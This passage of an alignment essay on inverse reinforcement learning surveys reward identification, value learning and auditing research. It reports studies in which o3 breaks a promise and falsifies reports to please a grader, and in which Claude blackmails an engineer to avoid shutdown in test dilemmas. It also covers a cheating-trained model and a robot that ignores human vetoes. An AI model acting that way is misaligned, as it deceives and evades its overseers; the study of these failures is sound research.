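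The other bound doesn't need any demonstrator to be nearly optimal. Consider a wrong reward $\tilde{r}$, under which $d^*$ loses more than $\delta$ (here an error in return, not a failure probability). The theorem requires that for each such $\tilde{r}$ there is a demonstrator $k$ and a reward $r'$ that makes $d^*$ optimal, with two properties. Demonstrator $k$'s loss under $r'$ is at most $\delta$ below her declared level, and $d^*$ outperforms her by more under $\tilde{r}$ than under $r'$. Then

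$$\ell(\tilde{r}, d_k) = \ell(\tilde{r}, d^*) + \tilde{r} \cdot (d^* - d_k) > \delta + r' \cdot (d^* - d_k) \geq \delta + (\varepsilon_k - \delta) = \varepsilon_k.$$

The learner rejects $\tilde{r}$ because the demonstrator would lose more than her level under it. If the learner can reject every wrong reward this way, the largest loss is at most $\delta$. The proof also shows that a demonstrator can't help the learner reject wrong rewards if her level is far above anything she could lose under a correct reward.

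Even a loss of zero doesn't identify the reward, because a constant reward is always a solution too. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward under which the demonstrators, on average, most outperform a baseline policy known to be poor.

Two experiments tested this on a grid of 400 cells with 20 portals, some of which offer shortcuts to the goal. In the first, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the second, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal. The comparison method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, fits one reward to all the demonstrations by assuming noisily optimal behaviour. The table gives the loss of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps.

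| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Joint feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Joint feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The advantage is clearest with the specialists. Nineteen of the 20 ignore any given portal, so a method that rewards what demonstrators usually do learns to ignore it too. Rewards in the joint feasible set must also be consistent with the behavior of the one demonstrator who uses it.

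Kim and colleagues tested the same idea with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool and made dummy calls to the rest. The trained model scored the correct response above a response with at most one error 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five, while maximum entropy averaged 32%, worse than chance. The test shows that the model learned to score responses better, but not that optimising its scores would produce better responses.

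### Where the levels come from

A demonstrator's level is an upper bound on how much true reward she loses, so stating it requires already knowing something about the true reward. The level is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it can exclude the reversed reward. If the driver hated the beach, she would lose 0.6 by turning left, so any level below 0.6 excludes the reversed reward.

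Declaring too low a level of suboptimality also rules out the true reward. The brother loses 0.6 by turning right. If the learner declares a level of 0.3 for him, it will infer that $b - j$ is at most 0.5, when it is 1. If it declares both siblings optimal, the only remaining possibility is $b = j$, which would mean that neither of them cares where they end up.

In the grid experiments, Kim and colleagues declared a level of 0.1 for every demonstrator, whether she knew one portal or all 20. When the levels are unknown, they suggest starting with high ones and lowering them while checking performance on validation data. This requires a separate measure of success, such as lap times in racing, which a learner trying to find out what someone wants may not have. Kim and colleagues leave a more principled way of choosing the levels to future work.

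## Which guarantee do the uses in alignment need?

Alignment researchers need to know more about a person's reward for some uses than for others. The table gives the requirement for five uses.

| Use | What has to be small |
|---|---|
| Copying a skilled person in familiar conditions | The performance gap |
| Acting under changed conditions | The transfer error, over every change that may happen |
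| Doing better than the demonstrator | The loss compared with the best possible policy, including the part that comes from her own mistakes |
| Auditing what a system pursues | The error in any part of the reward that could change the auditor's verdict |
| Supplying a reward for another system to optimise | The error in the return of every policy that the system might find |

### Copying a skilled person

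A learner that faces the same situations as the expert needs only a small performance gap, because her reasons for acting don't matter. Shah (2019), in *What is narrow value learning?*, counts this as the simplest form of "narrow value learning", in which a system behaves as people want within some domain but isn't expected to cope with new circumstances. According to Shah, most research on inverse reinforcement learning has this aim. Researchers prefer inverse reinforcement learning to cloning because they hope it will need fewer demonstrations and generalise a little further.

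A reader's comment on Shah's essay adds another reason. Suppose the expert does each of two things half the time, and the learner can reproduce only the first. A cloned policy will still attempt the second thing half the time and produce nonsense. A learner that infers a reward can conclude that the first is good enough and always do that.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that imitation is probably safe too. They note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating people very badly, and training pushes an advanced imitator to imitate them well.

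Cohen and Hutter reply to six objections, most of which involve some part of the imitator pursuing a goal of its own. In one, good prediction requires deciding what to think about, so the system develops a component whose goal is accurate prediction. That component could predict better with more computers, so it tries to seize them. Cohen and Hutter answer that the component would first have to believe that its choices affect the outside world. Until a computation finishes, the component's choices have only affected that computation. A model of the world in which they affect nothing else fits all of the component's experience and is simpler, so the component has no reason to look for ways to affect the outside world.

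One could also object that nobody knows what people would do with total control, because nobody has had it. A bound on the performance gap is little help here, because a cloned policy that departs from the expert's in one conversation in a million loses almost nothing on average. Over a billion conversations, it would still depart about a thousand times, and we couldn't tell from the bound what it would do in those conversations.

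Stuart Russell, who posed the inverse problem with Andrew Ng in 2000, considers imitation dangerous. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that people choose their words to achieve goals, such as winning an argument, selling a product or persuading someone to marry them. A language model that learns to imitate those choices may acquire the goals too, and something in a conversation may activate one of them. Russell's example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which urged a journalist at length to leave his wife. The goals needn't be consistent, so the same model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

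Such a model is a good imitator by the standard of the performance gap, but that gap measures success by the demonstrator's reward. A system that imitates a salesperson perfectly has a gap of zero and makes as many sales as the salesperson, whether or not the customers need the product. Copying is therefore appropriate only when the user would want a machine to pursue the demonstrator's goals. Cohen and Hutter's argument still holds, because people who want to sell things rarely want human extinction, but it rules out only that one outcome. It also covers only systems trained purely to imitate, whereas developers usually train language models further with reinforcement learning.

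### Acting under changed conditions

The driver's left turn was worth copying until the roadworks began. After that, what matters is the transfer error.

Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes two kinds of preference that a system might learn, at opposite ends of a spectrum. At the ambitious end, the system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing them if she died tomorrow. At the narrow end, it learns her current subgoals, such as scheduling an appointment. Subgoals are easier to observe, but they are worth pursuing only while they serve the person's real aims. A learner might correctly infer that the driver wants to be on the left road, but the roadworks make that subgoal useless.

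Shah uses "narrow" slightly differently, to describe the range of situations in which a system behaves well. A system that knows what food someone likes is very narrow, and one that helps her achieve her life goals is very general. When the range includes every possible situation, narrow value learning becomes much like ambitious value learning.

This range plays the same role as the set $\mathcal{P}$ in the definition of the transfer error. Most applications involve some changes to the expert's environment, but not every possible one, so a developer who can list the likely changes may need to identify much less than the whole reward. For example, a delivery company might know that roads will close but that customers will still want their parcels on time.

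This approach is limited because nobody can list every change in advance. Continuing feedback can help, since a person who corrects the learner on each new task limits its total number of mistakes, even if it never identifies her reward. But someone has to notice each mistake, and the harm it does has to be tolerable to her.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

To do better than a driver who turns right out of habit, the learner has to know which of her choices were mistakes.

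In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano isolates this difficulty by assuming that we have unlimited computing power and a table showing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. The table provides far more data than any theorem about demonstrations assumes, yet Christiano still regards the problem as wide open.

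Christiano considers inverse reinforcement learning a powerful way to match an expert. He argues that accuracy can't take a learner beyond the expert's performance, because the most accurate model of a person also reproduces her mistakes. A model of her mistakes determines which parts of her behaviour the learner should discard. Ordinary machine learning can't supply this model, since it selects models by how well they predict. Christiano doubts that specifying how people depart from rationality would be any easier than specifying a complete model of human behaviour.

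Simple error models, such as those that treat mistakes as random noise, work in practice. Christiano accepts this for narrow domains where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one place to another. He expects them to fail for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences of a decision spread far beyond one domain. If he is right, success on today's tasks is weak evidence that these models will work on the tasks where exceeding human performance matters most.

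A learner can also be trained on human approval. Shah points out that a supervisor can often judge behaviour she couldn't produce herself, so a system trained on her judgements can surpass her. For example, someone who can't park in a tight space can still see whether a car is parked well. This approach avoids having to model the mistakes in her actions, but it relies on her judgements being accurate. If she approves holiday plans by looking at photographs, the learner may choose places that photograph well but are miserable to visit. Approval is enough when she can reliably tell a good result from one that only looks good.

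A more ambitious idea is to ask people how they want their lives to go. In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), a reader suggests to Shah that we first learn what kind of environment a person would want for working out her own values. Shah replies that this treats everything people do as possibly mistaken except what they say about how they want to live. He thinks this assumption is better than most models of human error but could still be wrong. For example, people might say they want to be free from manipulation when they would have been better off letting an AI system argue with them about what they care about.

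Shah defines ambitious value learning as learning a utility function that lets a system exceed human performance, and considers it difficult and probably the wrong aim. Even a method that worked with unlimited data could fail if the system acted before its estimate was good enough, or faced situations unlike those it had learned from.

### Auditing what a system pursues

An auditor wants to know what a system is aiming for, often to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tested. Good behaviour in familiar tests is weak evidence of the system's goal. Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a video game in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end.

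The auditor can tell two candidate goals apart without recovering the whole reward, by finding a situation where they lead to different behaviour. For example, roadworks between the beach and the town distinguish Reward A from Reward B.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used this approach on language models. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. A model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed about the grader:

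1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how often each showed the behaviour in question.

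Changing only a model's beliefs about the grader would have given ambiguous results, because the model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been unreliable, since a capable model might not believe them or might realise it was being tested.

In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then complete its work only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often two versions of OpenAI's o3 broke it. Both come from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

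| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could falsify reports to regulators. Over the training run, the model also became more likely to side with the grader on neutral questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Its choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

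These differences are large enough to detect with little data. By Hoeffding's inequality, 13 runs are enough to tell a rate of 87% from one of 9% with 95% confidence, and 289 to tell 40% from 24%. Højmark and colleagues used about 300 for each rate. Creating the right situation was harder. They had to revise their documents and training method extensively before the results became reliable. If the method found nothing in a new model, it would therefore be unclear whether the model was harmless or the documents had failed.

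They also tested the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader over users. Another test used a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On one question of coding style, its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the corresponding shifts were 15 and 2 points.

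This method compares candidate goals the auditor has thought of in advance. It doesn't estimate a reward or put an upper bound on how far the model's goals might be from the developers'. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that something they didn't test, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence behaviour more than the grader does. The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run. Even so, the method partly answers Russell's 2023 complaint that there was no way to find out what objectives language models had formed.

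### When training improves only the test

Developers who find bad behaviour in a test can train the model on similar cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of this training. They tested Anthropic's Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which the models could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to the test, in which the AI always behaved well. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also discussed its values and ethics reduced it to about 3%, and nearly three times as many such examples reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. They warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without removing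 much of it.

A very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked better. A model trained on 3 million tokens of this data did as well on the original test as one trained on the largest set of test-like cases, which had about 85 million tokens, and it did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%.

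Both results fit the theory of identification. Refusing to blackmail someone in thousands of similar stories is consistent with caring about honesty, but also with a habit of refusing in such stories. Advice that gives reasons and covers many different dilemmas rules out more of these possibilities. In the theorems, a demonstration consists only of states and actions, so none of the bounds covers what a learner can gain from the reasons.

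But the experiment doesn't show that the model had a stable bad goal. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude fell back on what it had learned about AI characters from its original training text, which includes science fiction. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a different name, which supports this explanation. They also say that their audits can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

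### How far the theorems apply to language models

OpenAI and Anthropic did not train these models by inverse reinforcement learning, and neither experiment has an $\varepsilon$ or a known true reward. The theorems show that matching behaviour can leave the goal undetermined, but which goal a model acquires in training is an empirical question.

The model's role also differs between the two experiments. Kutasov and colleagues train a model on examples of good behaviour, so the model is the learner. Højmark and colleagues investigate a model's aims, so the researchers are the learners and the model takes the expert's place. Their two copies of the model resemble one expert in two environments only if the extra training changed nothing but the model's beliefs. They give reasons to think this is the case, but did not compare the original and retrained models across a broad range of unrelated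 tasks.

Most of the theory also assumes that a single reward explains everything the expert does, but a language model may not have one. Russell expects different conversations to activate different goals, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. An audit of coding tasks may therefore reveal little about how the same model behaves when giving medical advice.

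### Supplying a reward for another system to optimise

An optimiser searches for the policy that scores highest, which may be one that no person has ever followed. The reward therefore has to be accurate for every policy the optimiser might find, or at least never overestimate one. Accuracy on average isn't enough, as the quarry example showed.

Developers often try to relax this requirement by penalising the optimiser for departing from a trusted policy, with the departure measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For language models, the trusted policy is usually an imitation of human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty becomes unreliable when the trusted policy is a prediction of what people would do.

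The driver example shows how this can happen. Suppose an imitator gives a fixed probability of 0.001 to her going to the quarry in any hour, whatever she did before. A system that spends 20 hours there then has a divergence of 20 × ln 1000, or about 138. Now suppose her habits are uncertain, and the imitator gives a probability of 0.001 to the possibility that she always goes to the quarry. The divergence is then at most ln 1000, or 6.9, for the whole 20 hours. Once the system has spent an hour or two there, the imitator gives a high probability to its staying, so further hours add almost nothing to the divergence. Demonstrations can make such a possibility very unlikely in familiar places, but in unfamiliar ones there is little evidence against it.

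In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, instead of giving them a fixed reward. The machines start out uncertain about those preferences and learn about them from human behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) turned this into a game between a person and a robot. The person's reward determines both players' scores, but only the person knows it at the start.

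The game also changes what counts as a good demonstration. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a person who acts optimally as if she were alone is not, in general, the best partner for the robot. For example, a driver who would always stay at the beach if she were alone might visit the town once to show the robot what she would do there.

Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to accept human control. Suppose it could book the driver a trip, which it believes is worth 1 to her with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Booking at once is worth 0.2 on average. If she can veto the trip, asking her first is worth 0.6 when she always judges correctly, but only 0.2 when she judges correctly 60% of the time, which is no better than booking at once. If she is less reliable than that, the robot expects to do better by ignoring her. A robot that is wrongly certain she would enjoy the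 trip also expects no benefit from asking.

The argument therefore depends on the robot's initial beliefs and on its model of her mistakes, the difficulty Christiano pointed out. Russell cites extensions to people who are imperfectly rational or don't know their own preferences, but his guarantee that the robot is not harmful on average rests on assumptions about its initial beliefs. He notes that if no further evidence can arrive, an uncertain robot behaves exactly like one that is certain that the reward is the average of the possible rewards. This applies to any part of the reward that the person's behaviour can't reveal, so keeping the robot uncertain doesn't remove the need to identify the reward.

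Even a perfect reward wouldn't determine what the second system pursues. The late version of o3 had learned to pursue a favorable verdict from the grader, at least in the tasks Højmark and colleagues tested. A system like that could score perfectly under a correct reward while it was being graded, but no bound on the reward's accuracy limits what the system would do once the grading stopped.
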